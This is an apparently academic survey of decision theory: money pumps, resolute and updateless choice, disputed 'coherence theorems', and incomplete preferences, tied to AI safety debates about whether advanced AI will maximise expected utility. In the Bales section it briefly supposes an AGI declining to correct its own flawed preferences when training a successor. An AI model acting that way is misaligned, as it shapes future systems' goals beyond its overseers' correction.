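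The same point applies to an agent that makes itself unable to deviate from its plan. A machine could work this way if its program selected a plan once and never ran the selection again. But the machine would then have no choice to make at what the tree shows as a later choice point. Its designer has given it a way to bind itself, as Ulysses had, and the original decision tree did not include that option.

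An agent might instead care about keeping to its plans. The outcomes would then include "the million, having kept to the plan" and "the gamble, having abandoned it", and the agent could prefer keeping to the plan without any conflict. Gustafsson asks why anyone should care about this for its own sake, since the agent's reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed and merely having made the plan gives it no new reason. Some writers describe the agent as having a second-order preference for steadfastness, in addition to its ordinary preferences. Gustafsson replies that if the agent cares about steadfastness, its ordinary preferences should already reflect this.

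The mildest version of resoluteness requires the agent to follow its plan only when it does not prefer another option. This does not help in Tree 1, where the agent prefers the gamble. It matters more for agents that have no preference between some of their options.

Even if these arguments succeed in showing that resolute choice cannot make a preference for A over B and D over C rational, they do not show that resolute agents behave like expected utility maximisers. On every version of resolute choice in which the agent carries out its plans, it plays safe in Tree 1 and gambles in Tree 2. Even the agent that revises its preferences does not settle on a single utility function, because it makes one revision in Tree 1 and a different one, or none, in Tree 2.

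### Replies to the objection

Machina argues that the dilemma misdescribes the agent's preferences. The agent's preference for the gamble when it faces the two options with no history is separate from its preference in Tree 1, where it has already borne a risk. When the mother refuses a second toss, she is still acting on her preferences, because her view of fairness all along was that each child should have a one-half chance.

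This answer needs a reason why the earlier risk still matters. The mother has one, since Benjamin had his chance. The reason in Tree 1 is less clear. If the agent had not reached the choice, it would have received $1 million, but that possibility is gone and cannot affect what the agent will get. An agent that cares only about money seems to have no reason to consider it.

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), the philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz argues that foresight and resoluteness are compatible, although McClennen and Machina had treated them as rival approaches. He calls the combination "wise choice". A wise agent predicts what it will do later, as a sophisticated agent does, but it also knows that adopting a plan may shift its later preferences towards that plan. In a Swedish article of the same year, Rabinowicz explains that an agent may be more or less able to adjust its preferences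 in this way.

Suppose that having planned to play safe raises the score of the million at the choice point by 0.2, from 1 to 1.2. In Tree 1, the gamble still scores higher, at 1.653, so the wise agent foresees that it would gamble and does not count on playing safe. If the gamble offered only a 75% chance of $5 million, it would score 1.125. The wise agent would then keep to its safe plan, whereas a sophisticated agent, which gives the plan no extra weight, would gamble. The wise agent therefore acts like a resolute agent in some trees and like a sophisticated agent in others.

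To allow this flexibility, Rabinowicz has to reject two assumptions. A wise agent violates separability, because its plan affects how it compares the remaining options. It also doesn't treat every tree as a single choice among complete plans, because it may be unable to carry out some of those plans. This is a believable picture of people, who keep some resolutions and break others. But as a defence of the agent's original preferences, it faces Gustafsson's point about revision whenever the adjustment affects what the agent chooses.

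*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) gives a more ambitious reply to Thornley. On this view, the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events, and it stays the same at every choice point. The agent prefers to carry out the plan that is best overall, so in Tree 1 it does not act against its preference and has not revised anything. It seems to do so only if one assumes that its real preferences at a choice point concern just the remaining options.

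The author's example, an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, is a poor one for the purpose. As one commenter pointed out, agents that obey independence also stick to their plans, so the author needed an agent that follows its plan even though it would act differently if it chose afresh from the remaining options. Another commenter noted that when bets multiply the agent's wealth, maximising the growth rate is the same as maximising expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. The risk-weighted agent in Tree 1 is a better example, because it would gamble if it chose afresh.

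With that substitution, the reply escapes the dilemma as Thornley states it, because an agent can have a definite preference between whole plans without any further preference between their parts. The reply doesn't answer Gustafsson's other question, which is why branches that did not occur should influence an agent that can no longer reach them. A commenter on the post made the complaint more bluntly, saying that such an agent passes up gains it could still get. The complaint assumes that the agent should judge the options by what they offer from now on, which the resolute agent rejects.

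### Caring about branches that did not happen

Some AI safety researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion from similar considerations. Scott Garrabrant wrote in a December 2022 comment, which the same post quotes at length, that "the concept of expected utility maximization is a mistake". As far as he knew, every argument for utility assumes or implies that when an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which the observation went differently. He thought John von Neumann overlooked this because he was busy inventing the field.

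Garrabrant's alternative is an updateless agent, which chooses a complete policy from the point of view it had before making any observations. The policy can include different actions for different observations. But when the agent judges a move, it considers how the policy does in all the worlds that were possible at the start, including those it has since ruled out. In Tree 1, an updateless agent with the risk-weighted ranking considers the 89% branch even after learning that it is not in that branch, so it takes the certain million.

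Updateless and resolute agents can make the same choices for different reasons. A resolute agent keeps to a plan it made earlier, whereas an updateless agent can work out the best policy when it reaches the choice point, as long as it reasons from the earlier point of view. This may help with the objection that a past decision gives the agent no reason to act now, since the updateless agent does not rely on one. But the updateless agent still has to explain why it cares about worlds it has ruled out.

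Garrabrant's description fits Hammond's separability premise well. It fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms less directly, because they include no observations. An agent could reject independence for single lotteries without any view about how to respond to new information. But someone who argues for independence, rather than assuming it, usually has to consider what the agent would do after learning how part of the lottery turned out.

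Fallenstein's 2012 argument for independence is a clear case. Suppose one result of an experiment would make a course of action more attractive to an agent, and the other result would make it no less attractive. Fallenstein thinks the agent should then already find it more attractive. In Tree 1, the agent can plan to gamble or plan to play safe. If it learns that it has reached the choice, gambling looks better. If it learns that it has not, both plans lead to the same million. So the agent should favour gambling before it learns anything.

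The risk-weighted agent that favours playing safe can answer that its later judgement would leave out the 89% branch, which its present judgement includes. If the agent still counted that branch when it reached the choice, gambling would not look better to it then. Fallenstein's argument thus depends on the assumption that Garrabrant identified.

*On The Independence Axiom* gives a different answer. It grants that independence is almost trivial for the perfect reasoner Fallenstein imagines, which compares complete plans for every situation, because such a reasoner stands outside time. That seems to concede too much, since a resolute agent also compares complete plans and can still rank them with r(p) = p².

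In 2009, Wei Dai, another writer on decision theory and AI, had connected independence with the treatment of information. His subject was indexical uncertainty, or uncertainty about who or where one is. Someone who knows there are two copies of them in identical rooms may know everything about the world except which copy they are. Dai pointed out that this kind of uncertainty does not satisfy independence.

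We can see why by supposing that the copies will meet later and share what they have. One copy will receive a torch, and the other can choose between batteries and a sandwich. Independence would require the preference between batteries and a sandwich to stay the same whatever the person gets "in the case where I am the other copy". But unlike in an ordinary lottery, both outcomes happen, so the other copy's torch makes the batteries more useful.

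In the comments on Dai's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that the point extends to more general kinds of uncertainty. This is harder to accept, because only one result of an ordinary coin toss happens, and nobody can put batteries into a torch they would have received if the coin had landed the other way. To treat the two cases alike, an agent has to care about unrealised possibilities in something like the way it cares about a copy of itself. Machina's mother cares about one such possibility, the result in which Benjamin would have won, but many agents may not.

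Dai wrote up his updateless decision theory two months later, drawing on that discussion. The theory still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, which Dai called a placeholder. In 2026, he wrote that as far as he knew the problem was still open.

An updateless agent therefore need not depart from expected utility, because it can rank complete policies by their expected utility. If it does, the branch it has missed in each of Trees 1 and 2 adds the same amount to the value of gambling as to the value of playing safe, so that branch cancels out of the comparison. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the agent gambles in both trees, as an ordinary expected utility maximiser does. An updateless agent plays safe in Tree 1 and gambles in Tree 2 only if it ranks whole policies by a rule that violates independence, such as the risk-weighted rule.

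## Exploitation arguments and what their critics say

An agent that rejects expected utility can still act in every decision tree, but in some trees it loses money as a result. Money-pump arguments build on this. If every departure from expected utility could lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, that would be a reason to call the departures irrational, and perhaps also to expect that very capable agents will not show them.

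### What a money pump has to show

Gustafsson begins with a story set in 1955. A university has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000. She would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, so after three swaps she has the full professorship again and has lost $60.

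As it stands, the story proves little, because she never looks ahead. If she knows that all three offers are coming, she can predict that she would pay to swap the associate post for the full professorship. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her back where she started with less money, so she refuses it. She stops after one swap, with a job she prefers to her original one.

Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole decision problem from the start and to use foresight, because otherwise a loss may show only that the exploiter knew more than the agent.

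The dean can still make money if he asks for it first. For $20, he will let her keep the full professorship and go home. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that too, she can choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. She works backwards:

- At the end, she would take the assistant post over the full professorship.
- When he offers the associate post, she would therefore accept it, since she prefers it to the assistant post.
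- At the start, her real choice is between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, so she pays the $20.

She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing both offers and choosing it at the end.

In this version, each move that her reasoning recommends ends the negotiation, so the argument doesn't depend on what she would do after making a mistake. Some earlier money pumps did depend on this, which is a weakness because someone who has already acted irrationally has less reason to trust her own later choices.

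Some critics object that money-pump arguments would also condemn perfectly good preferences, since an endless series of offers can trap an agent who has them. Suppose each trade adds to the agent's money, but an agent who accepts every trade must return all the gains and pay a penalty. Each trade looks worth making when the agent comes to it. Gustafsson replies that an agent who expected to accept all the later trades would refuse the first one, so foresight cannot require it to accept them all. He only sketches an answer to where the agent should stop.

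### The pump for independence

An agent violates independence if it prefers x to y, but prefers "y with probability α, otherwise z" to "x with probability α, otherwise z". Gustafsson's money pump against such an agent has five steps.

1. The agent starts with the mixture that contains y.
2. A trader offers to leave it alone in return for a small fee. If the agent refuses, chance decides between y and z, and if the result is y, the trader will offer to swap it for x at no charge.
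3. The agent would accept that swap, because it prefers x to y. It therefore sees that refusing to pay amounts to choosing the mixture that contains x.
4. It prefers the mixture that contains y, even after paying the fee. So it pays.
5. It could have kept the same mixture for free by refusing both offers. However the chance event turns out, it has what it would have had anyway, less the fee.

The argument needs these assumptions:

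- The agent is sophisticated and satisfies separability.
- If it prefers one option to another, there is some price it would pay for the preferred one. (Otherwise it could avoid every money pump by never paying for anything.)
- It is irrational to pay for something that one knows one could keep for free.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force an otherwise rational agent to do this in some possible situation, even if the situation never arises.

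Tree invariance, which Hammond needed, is not on the list. Gustafsson objects only when the shape of the tree makes the agent pay.

Tree 1 is an example of this pump, with an 11% chance of reaching the choice between x and y. Here x is the 10/11 chance of $5 million, and y and z are both $1 million. The risk-weighted agent prefers x to y, but it prefers the mixture containing y ($1 million for certain) to the mixture containing x (lottery B).

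Suppose the sophisticated agent can avoid the tree by accepting $1 million minus a fee, which has a utility of 0.995. It foresees that it would gamble if it reached the choice, so it values the tree at 0.9901. It therefore pays the fee, although playing safe in the tree would have given it the full $1 million. If its utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, the fee is $5,000, and the agent would have paid up to $9,900.

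No expected utility maximiser that prefers more money pays this fee. If it would take the certain million at the choice point, it gets the full $1 million by entering. If it would gamble there, the independence axiom implies that it finds the whole tree at least as good as the million.

In the pump, then, two agents with complete preferences behave differently. Gustafsson concludes that the agent that pays has irrational preferences. People who accept this have a reason to give up the risk-weighted rule, but the argument relies on the fact that agents following the rule would do something that no expected utility maximiser does.

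A defender of the sophisticated agent can say that it made no mistake. It couldn't rely on itself to play safe, so the full $1 million wasn't available to it, just as sailing home untied wasn't available to Ulysses. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is rational, given the agent's preferences. He criticises the preferences, because they stop the agent from carrying out the better plan.

The naive, resolute and recursive agents all enter the tree, as they did when entering came with a bonus, so they avoid the fee. Of the three, only the resolute agent then takes the safe option, which guarantees the full $1 million. This is why Gustafsson has to argue separately against resolute choice.

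### A coin toss before Allais's problems

Gustafsson constructs another money pump against agents who make Allais's choices. Suppose an agent has a ticket that gives it lottery C if a fair coin lands heads and lottery B if it lands tails. After the toss, but before the lottery runs, it can pay a fee worth 0.002 in utility to swap C for D or B for A. The risk-weighted agent would accept either swap, because D minus the fee scores 0.018 against 0.0121 for C, and A minus the fee scores 0.998 against 0.9901 for B.

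Before the toss, someone offers to cancel the later swaps for a fee of 0.001. The sophisticated agent knows that it will end up with an even mixture of A and D, less 0.002, if it refuses this deal, and an even mixture of B and C, less 0.001, if it accepts. The two mixtures give the same chances of the same prizes, so it chooses the lower fee. It has paid 0.001 to keep a ticket it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

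The agent's attitude to risk does not affect this comparison, because the lotteries differ only in the fee. Gustafsson must also assume that an agent prefers a lottery to the same lottery with every outcome made slightly worse. He points out that even very cautious agents can accept this assumption.

The same method works against a maxmin agent betting on Ellsberg's urn. The ticket gives a bet on "red or yellow" if the coin lands heads and a bet on black if it lands tails, so it has an even chance of paying $100 whatever colour the agent draws. After heads, the agent would pay to swap its bet for "black or yellow", and after tails it would pay to swap for red. With both swaps, the ticket still has an even chance of paying whatever the colour, so this agent too pays a smaller fee before the toss to prevent them.

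The recursive agent reacts differently to the Allais version. Suppose each lottery runs as a single draw after the toss. The agent scores the ticket with the later swaps at about 0.263, after their fee, and the ticket without them at about 0.256. It therefore turns down the first offer and pays 0.002 after the toss. It ends up with the same chances of each prize as if it had refused every offer, but with less money. An observer who accepts Reduction will say it wasted the money. The agent disagrees, because it cares about the order in which risks resolve.

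These pumps work only against agents whose preferences reverse. An agent might prefer x to y but be indifferent between the two mixtures. To exploit this agent, Gustafsson makes x slightly worse, by so little that the agent still prefers it to y. The agent now prefers the mixture containing y to the one containing the worsened x, so its preference reverses and the original pump applies. This extension is necessary because ruling out reversals does not establish the full independence axiom that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. The extension also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and that making one prize in a lottery worse makes the lottery worse.

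### Thornley's audit of the theorems

Money-pump arguments depend on assumptions about rational choice that a critic can reject, so they are not theorems. Many writers on AI safety have made the stronger claim that theorems settle the question. *There are no coherence theorems* reconstructs their reasoning as follows: theorems show that any agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies; sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies; so we will be able to represent them as expected utility maximisers.

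Thornley uses the term "coherence theorem" for a theorem that would establish the opening claim. He examined the theorems these writers cite and concluded that none of them establishes it.

| Theorem | What it states | Thornley's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | It does not mention dominated strategies |
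| Savage | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It does not mention dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another representation theorem, for preferences between propositions | It does not mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book results | A set of bets can guarantee an agent a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or it updates them by some rule other than conditionalisation | They restrict beliefs and not preferences |
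| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every circumstance a positive probability | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

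Dutch books do involve exploitation. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will stay dry. They might pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. If they buy both, they spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. This is a good reason to keep one's degrees of belief consistent, but someone whose degrees of belief are consistent could still choose A and D in Allais's problems.

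The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Thornley objects that it assumes completeness. An agent with complete preferences can object instead that the theorem already averages over known chances. Suppose one policy is worth 3 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, a second is worth 0 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, and a cautious third is worth 1 either way. No expected utility maximiser picks the cautious policy, because whatever the chance of rain, one of the others is worth at least 1.5 on average. The cautious policy counts as dominated under the theorem because tossing a coin between the other two gives an average of 1.5 whether or not it rains.

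The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² values an even chance of 3 or 0 at 0.75, so it ranks the coin toss below the cautious policy in any weather. The theorem therefore cannot show that this agent is doing worse than it could by its own standards, unless the agent first accepts that lotteries should be compared by their averages.

Thornley traces the claim about AI to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley says that Omohundro overlooks completeness and continuity, and that his argument about risk is too quick to follow. Omohundro presents the risk argument as a simpler version of a 1987 argument by Green, but Green assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

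Gustafsson's book appeared after most of the writing that Thornley criticises, but Thornley does not think it makes the argument succeed. The book is about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction. Gustafsson can say that letting unreachable parts of the tree affect a choice is irrational. Someone predicting the behaviour of artificial agents has to claim that those parts will not affect what the agents do, which is easier to doubt.

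One can prove a narrower claim. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state to any other, and no series of moves back to its starting point costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, then it will not return to the first for free, let alone pay to, because the round trip would cost it money. This rules out the professor's kind of cycle, but it has no bearing on independence or continuity.

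Thornley goes further and says that the claim about dominated strategies is provably false. His counterexample is an agent with incomplete preferences and a policy that protects it from exploitation. The resolute risk-weighted agent is a counterexample with complete preferences. It always carries out the plan it ranked highest at the start, so it never ends up with a result that it initially ranked below another available one. It still plays safe in Tree 1 and gambles in Tree 2.

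### The dispute over the definition

Many readers objected to the title of Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter called it plainly wrong, arguing that the theorems exist and are relevant to whether agents act coherently. The commenter compared the post to an imaginary one called "There are no voting impossibility theorems", which would point out that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold and then accuse everyone who had discussed such theorems of making an error.

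The critic preferred to define a coherence theorem loosely, as one proving that an agent that follows certain principles will have a certain property. Another commenter favoured Yudkowsky's description, that if an agent is not "shooting itself in the foot" in one sense, we can view it as coherent in another sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Hammond's would both qualify under the loose definition. Hammond's would not qualify under Thornley's definition, because its premises concern the shape of decision trees, not dominated strategies.

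Thornley replied that he had taken his definition of "coherence theorem" from the writers he was criticising, and collected quotations from them in an appendix. He did not mind if people used the term more broadly. But he argued that, however the term is defined, either no theorem establishes what the argument about AI requires, or the existing theorems do not support its conclusion.

This seems right about the argument, even if the title invited the quarrel.

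The critic also doubted that many of the quoted writers held such a strong view. A powerful AI could satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one tiny matter that never arises. It would technically have no utility function, but this would hardly affect the case for worrying about it. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that departs from expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The objection that such a situation may never arise is separate, and Thornley says he is not making it.

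### What avoiding dominated strategies leaves open

Clifton and DiGiovanni argued in 2024 that even if a good agent must avoid dominated strategies, this requirement does very little to determine what it should do. In the example with three policies, a maximiser may bet on rain or on dry weather, depending on the probability it gives to rain, and neither bet is dominated. An agent that is confident enough to bet on rain without any evidence meets this standard as well as one that has studied the forecast.

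They also argue more broadly against the idea that we can choose a theory of rational belief or decision by seeing which one "wins", and they find similar problems with other meanings of winning. Some methods are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance after enough attempts, but we may not get many attempts at preventing a catastrophe. A good track record is evidence about the future only if we already have reasons to think that the same causes will be at work.

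They conclude that we need principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. People who accept different principles of this kind may act very differently without any of them pursuing a dominated strategy.

Clifton and DiGiovanni describe an agent that keeps a set of probability distributions and picks a permissible plan. A reader asked whether this agent would still avoid sure losses if it worked out its permissible plans afresh at every step and picked one of them, and one of the two writers agreed that it might not. To avoid sure losses, the agent also has to exclude plans that are dominated from its earlier point of view, so its past affects its present choice, as the resolute agent's does.

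### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats the argument as a prediction about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems roughly comparable to humans in creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks. He asks only whether we can model such systems as expected utility maximisers, not whether they calculate expected utilities.

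Bales argues that even complete immunity to money pumps would not make a system an expected utility maximiser, because nobody has found a money pump against violations of continuity. Gustafsson's closest example is an agent that will pay a fixed amount, say a penny, to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, whether the chance is 10%, 0.01% or even smaller. This may be unwise, but the penny buys a real reduction in risk, so the agent has not suffered a guaranteed loss.

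Bales thinks an AGI might plausibly behave this way. A system designed to promote wellbeing could treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A fraudster might try to take £100 from it by promising to prevent such suffering, but the system would have to consider whether the fraudster was lying, and whether it could do more to prevent infinite suffering by spending the £100 on something else.

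Bales also doubts that developers or competition would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences, like the professor. Presumably such boards rarely lose much as a result, or voting has other advantages that make up for the losses. He admits that such comparisons are only suggestive.

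His main argument weighs disadvantages against advantages. He argues that an exploitable preference does harm only if someone exploits it, or if events happen to have the same effect. An exploiter would have to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and be able to do so. An exploiter who cannot use a money pump can still use lies, threats or better information about the stock market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against these.

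Removing the preference can also take a lot of effort. Developers could put the same effort into making the system better at finance, which might protect it from more losses. Exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable when a system represents the world in fine detail.

Bales adds a less obvious drawback that applies when an AGI trains its own successor. Suppose the AGI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives its successor transitive preferences by making it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, which the AGI considers a worse outcome. An agent with cyclic preferences may therefore have a reason not to correct them in its successor.

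The fee example suggests that exploitation can be easier than Bales allows. A trader who finds the sophisticated agent at the entrance to Tree 1 can offer it $995,000 for its place. The trader then plays safe and collects $1 million, for a riskless profit of $5,000. The trader doesn't need a theory of the agent's preferences and can simply make a slightly low offer and see whether the agent accepts. Still, this works only in trees where the agent can sell its place before a choice that it expects to make badly by its current standards, and the example doesn't show how often such trees occur.

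Bales still accepts several weaker claims. He thinks the effort put into developing AGI will probably push it to avoid being exploited, particularly in situations it often meets and in dealings with people who could take advantage of it. We might therefore model it as an approximate expected utility maximiser in those situations. We could assume continuity to keep the model simple, as long as we remember that it is an assumption, or use a more permissive model that does without it.

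The expected utility model makes useful predictions only if we restrict the utility function, since any behaviour fits some utility function. To restrict it, Bales suggests studying current training methods or arguing that capable systems will tend to have simple goals. But once we know roughly what goals a system has, that knowledge may be more informative than the model. He would use the model alongside others, including game theory, and expects all of them to leave much uncertain.

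### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace had already defended a weaker claim of this kind for AI Impacts in 2021. She was replying to Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* had largely endorsed that argument. Grace accepts that any behaviour is possible for an expected utility maximiser, but argues that coherence considerations can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

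She also argues that an outside observer's ability to find a utility function does not make an agent coherent, because coherence depends on what the agent wants and believes as well as on what it does. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple are happily talking, while the other have not left because they cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary for now, but we should expect the second to leave when the argument ends.

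Her example of an artificial agent is an assistant that manages someone's gym membership. It buys a membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that looks worse than the original $5 one. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these goals differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

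Grace describes three ways in which such incentives might have an effect:

- The agent may notice that it is wasting money and reform its own preferences.
- Its developers, or a training process that rewards success, may reform them.
- More coherent agents may outcompete it.

Grace expects agents under pressure towards coherence to resemble their earlier selves, with fewer internal conflicts. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to develop a sudden, unrelated desire. Because it wastes less, it will also pursue its goals more effectively. She therefore thinks this pressure probably makes agents more goal-directed in the sense that worries people about AI.

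This answer assumes that something inside the agent, apart from its behaviour, counts as its preferences. Grace acknowledges that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a system that merely tends to behave in certain ways. Even then, a developer might want to change such a system. If someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and their AI pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money.

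She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She points out that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, citing their answers to Allais's problems as an example. She adds that this is weak evidence about machines, since computers have quickly learned other things that took humans that long.

It is also uncertain how an agent under this pressure would change. The sophisticated agent that pays $5,000 to avoid Tree 1 has an incentive to stop paying, and it could do so either by becoming an expected utility maximiser or by learning to carry out its plans. In the second case it would enter the tree, play safe and keep the $5,000, while still preferring A to B and D to C. Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble its earlier self, but this does not clearly favour either change, because the first would alter how the agent ranks lotteries and the second would alter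 what it does when it reaches a choice.

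## Incomplete preferences and the fact that one must choose

Most of the agents so far have ranked their options, even if they used the ranking in unusual ways. Some agents may not have a ranking. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. This person prefers neither fruit and isn't indifferent between them. That violates completeness, so no expected utility function represents the person's preferences. But they still have to take one of the fruits or go without, and many people think that whatever they do reveals a ranking.

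Grilo (2025), in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, defends completeness by arguing that people must express either a preference or indifference because "Reality forces them to do so." In his view, someone who donates to organisation A instead of organisation B implies that donating to A is at least as good, and someone who keeps the money implies that keeping it is at least as good as donating.

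Anthony DiGiovanni replied that when we ask why we should maximise expected utility, we want reasons for our choices. Someone who knows they must either donate or not donate still doesn't know whether it is rational to prefer donating, to prefer keeping the money, to be exactly indifferent, or none of these. He added that even if a person's overall preferences had to be complete, the values behind them need not be. A donor might rule out options that are stochastically dominated in total wellbeing, then choose among the rest on other moral grounds.

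DiGiovanni made a related point about Hammond's theorem in August 2026. The completeness in the theorem's conclusion describes the agent's behaviour, whereas he was asking whether we should have complete preferences when we compare our options to make a decision.

These replies answer Grilo's argument as an account of rational deliberation, but they don't yet show that an agent with incomplete preferences would behave differently from one with a complete ranking. Another commenter told Grilo that treating incomparable options as equally good would constrain how he compares other options. Grilo asked what the constraints would be, and the main one is transitivity.

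### The egg and the wedding album

*There are no coherence theorems* distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by slightly improving one option. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, they prefer that pot, so they were indifferent before. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, they may still have no preference between the egg and the album, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. In that case, they have a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

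Grilo does not think such gaps make sense. He says that if two options are exactly equally good, any improvement to one must settle the choice, and that if they are only roughly equal, a tiny improvement, such as one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of an extra dollar, may be too small to matter in practice. But the owner of the album cares about a whole dollar, since it settles the choice between the two eggs. DiGiovanni replies that a gap is not a kind of indifference, so what is true of exact indifference doesn't count against it.

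Gustafsson agrees that gaps need some feature like this to matter in practice. If we merely relabelled an expected utility maximiser's indifference as gaps, the maximiser would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap persists through at least some small worsening of one of the options.

Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. Suppose an agent always takes A+ over A. When offered A or B it picks A, and on a separate occasion, when offered B or A+, it picks B. If these choices maximised a single utility function u, then

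u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(A+) > u(A),

which is impossible. The agent has made a choice every time, as Grilo says it must, and still no expected utility maximiser makes the same choices.

An observer could say that the agent changed its mind about the album between the two occasions. We could check this by repeating the choices in a mixed order. If the agent keeps picking sometimes one and sometimes the other, with or without the dollar, a change of mind becomes a poor explanation.

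*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) takes a similar example from the economist David Kreps. A consumer prefers 4 cans of beer and 11 bottles of wine to 3 cans and 10 bottles, but can't compare either bundle with 20 cans and 6 bottles. The consumer may therefore choose the bundle with 3 cans over the one with 20, and the one with 20 over the one with 4.

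### What a single choice can show

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) point out in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that one choice between two options cannot refute completeness. They add that the axiom still has some content, because it implicitly requires an agent to make the same choices under the same conditions.

Robert Aumann's 1962 work helps explain why one choice is not enough. He looked for a single expected utility function that agrees with all of an agent's preferences, even if those preferences have gaps. Such a function gives a higher expected utility to the lottery the agent prefers, and equal expected utilities to lotteries the agent is indifferent between. Where there is a gap, the function may rank the two lotteries either way. We can call any such function admissible.

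*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren 2012) explains that maximising an admissible function over a menu always gives a lottery the agent could choose, because the agent prefers nothing else on the menu to it. But the function ranks every pair of lotteries, so it doesn't show which pairs the agent's preferences leave unranked.

In the egg example, we might give A a utility of 2 and A+ a utility of 2.1. Utilities of 1 and 3 are both admissible for B. If B has a utility of 1, choosing A over B maximises utility, and if B has a utility of 3, choosing B over A+ does. So each choice maximises utility under some admissible function, but no single function works for both choices.

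With more than two options, even one choice may fit no admissible function. We can see this by adapting an example from Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Suppose an employee thinks that a day of holiday is worth somewhere between $1,000 and $4,000 of salary, but has no more exact figure. She can choose among three jobs:

- $100,000 a year with 55 days of holiday
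- $200,000 a year with 5 days
- $140,000 a year with 25 days

She has a gap between any two of these jobs, so she may take the $140,000 job. But whatever fixed dollar value she puts on a day's holiday, at least one of the other two jobs is better. The $140,000 job beats the $100,000 job only if a day is worth less than about $1,333, and beats the $200,000 job only if a day is worth more than $3,000.

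She would prefer a coin toss between the other two jobs, which averages $150,000 and 30 days, to the job she took. Evren proves that if a menu includes every mixture of its lotteries and the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, the agent's possible choices are exactly those that maximise some admissible function. Adding the coin toss to her menu would rule out the $140,000 job.

### A judgement and a choice

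Some economists describe this kind of agent with two relations, a possibly incomplete one that records its judgements and a complete one that records its choices.

Gilboa and colleagues consider an official who must set environmental policy without knowing the relevant probabilities. The official works with a set of probability distributions. They call a policy "objectively" better than an alternative if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The official could then convince any reasonable person that the policy is better. Often neither policy passes this test, but the official still has to decide. For these cases, the official has a second, "subjective" ranking, which is complete and only has to be one that nobody can prove wrong.

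They compare the two relations to criminal and civil law. A criminal court that can't reach a firm judgement acquits by default. A civil court has no such default and must find for one party, even if its reasons are weaker.

In their model, the official fills the gaps with the maxmin rule, which compares the two policies by their lowest expected utilities. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start from the same incomplete judgements but complete them by letting the agent choose an option if its expected utility matches or exceeds the alternative's under at least one distribution in the set.

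Ellsberg's urn shows how the two methods differ. The chance of red is 1/3, and the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the agent's judgements don't rank a $100 bet on red against a $100 bet on black.

- Under the maxmin rule, the agent bets on red, but its choices in Ellsberg's two problems together violate the sure-thing principle.
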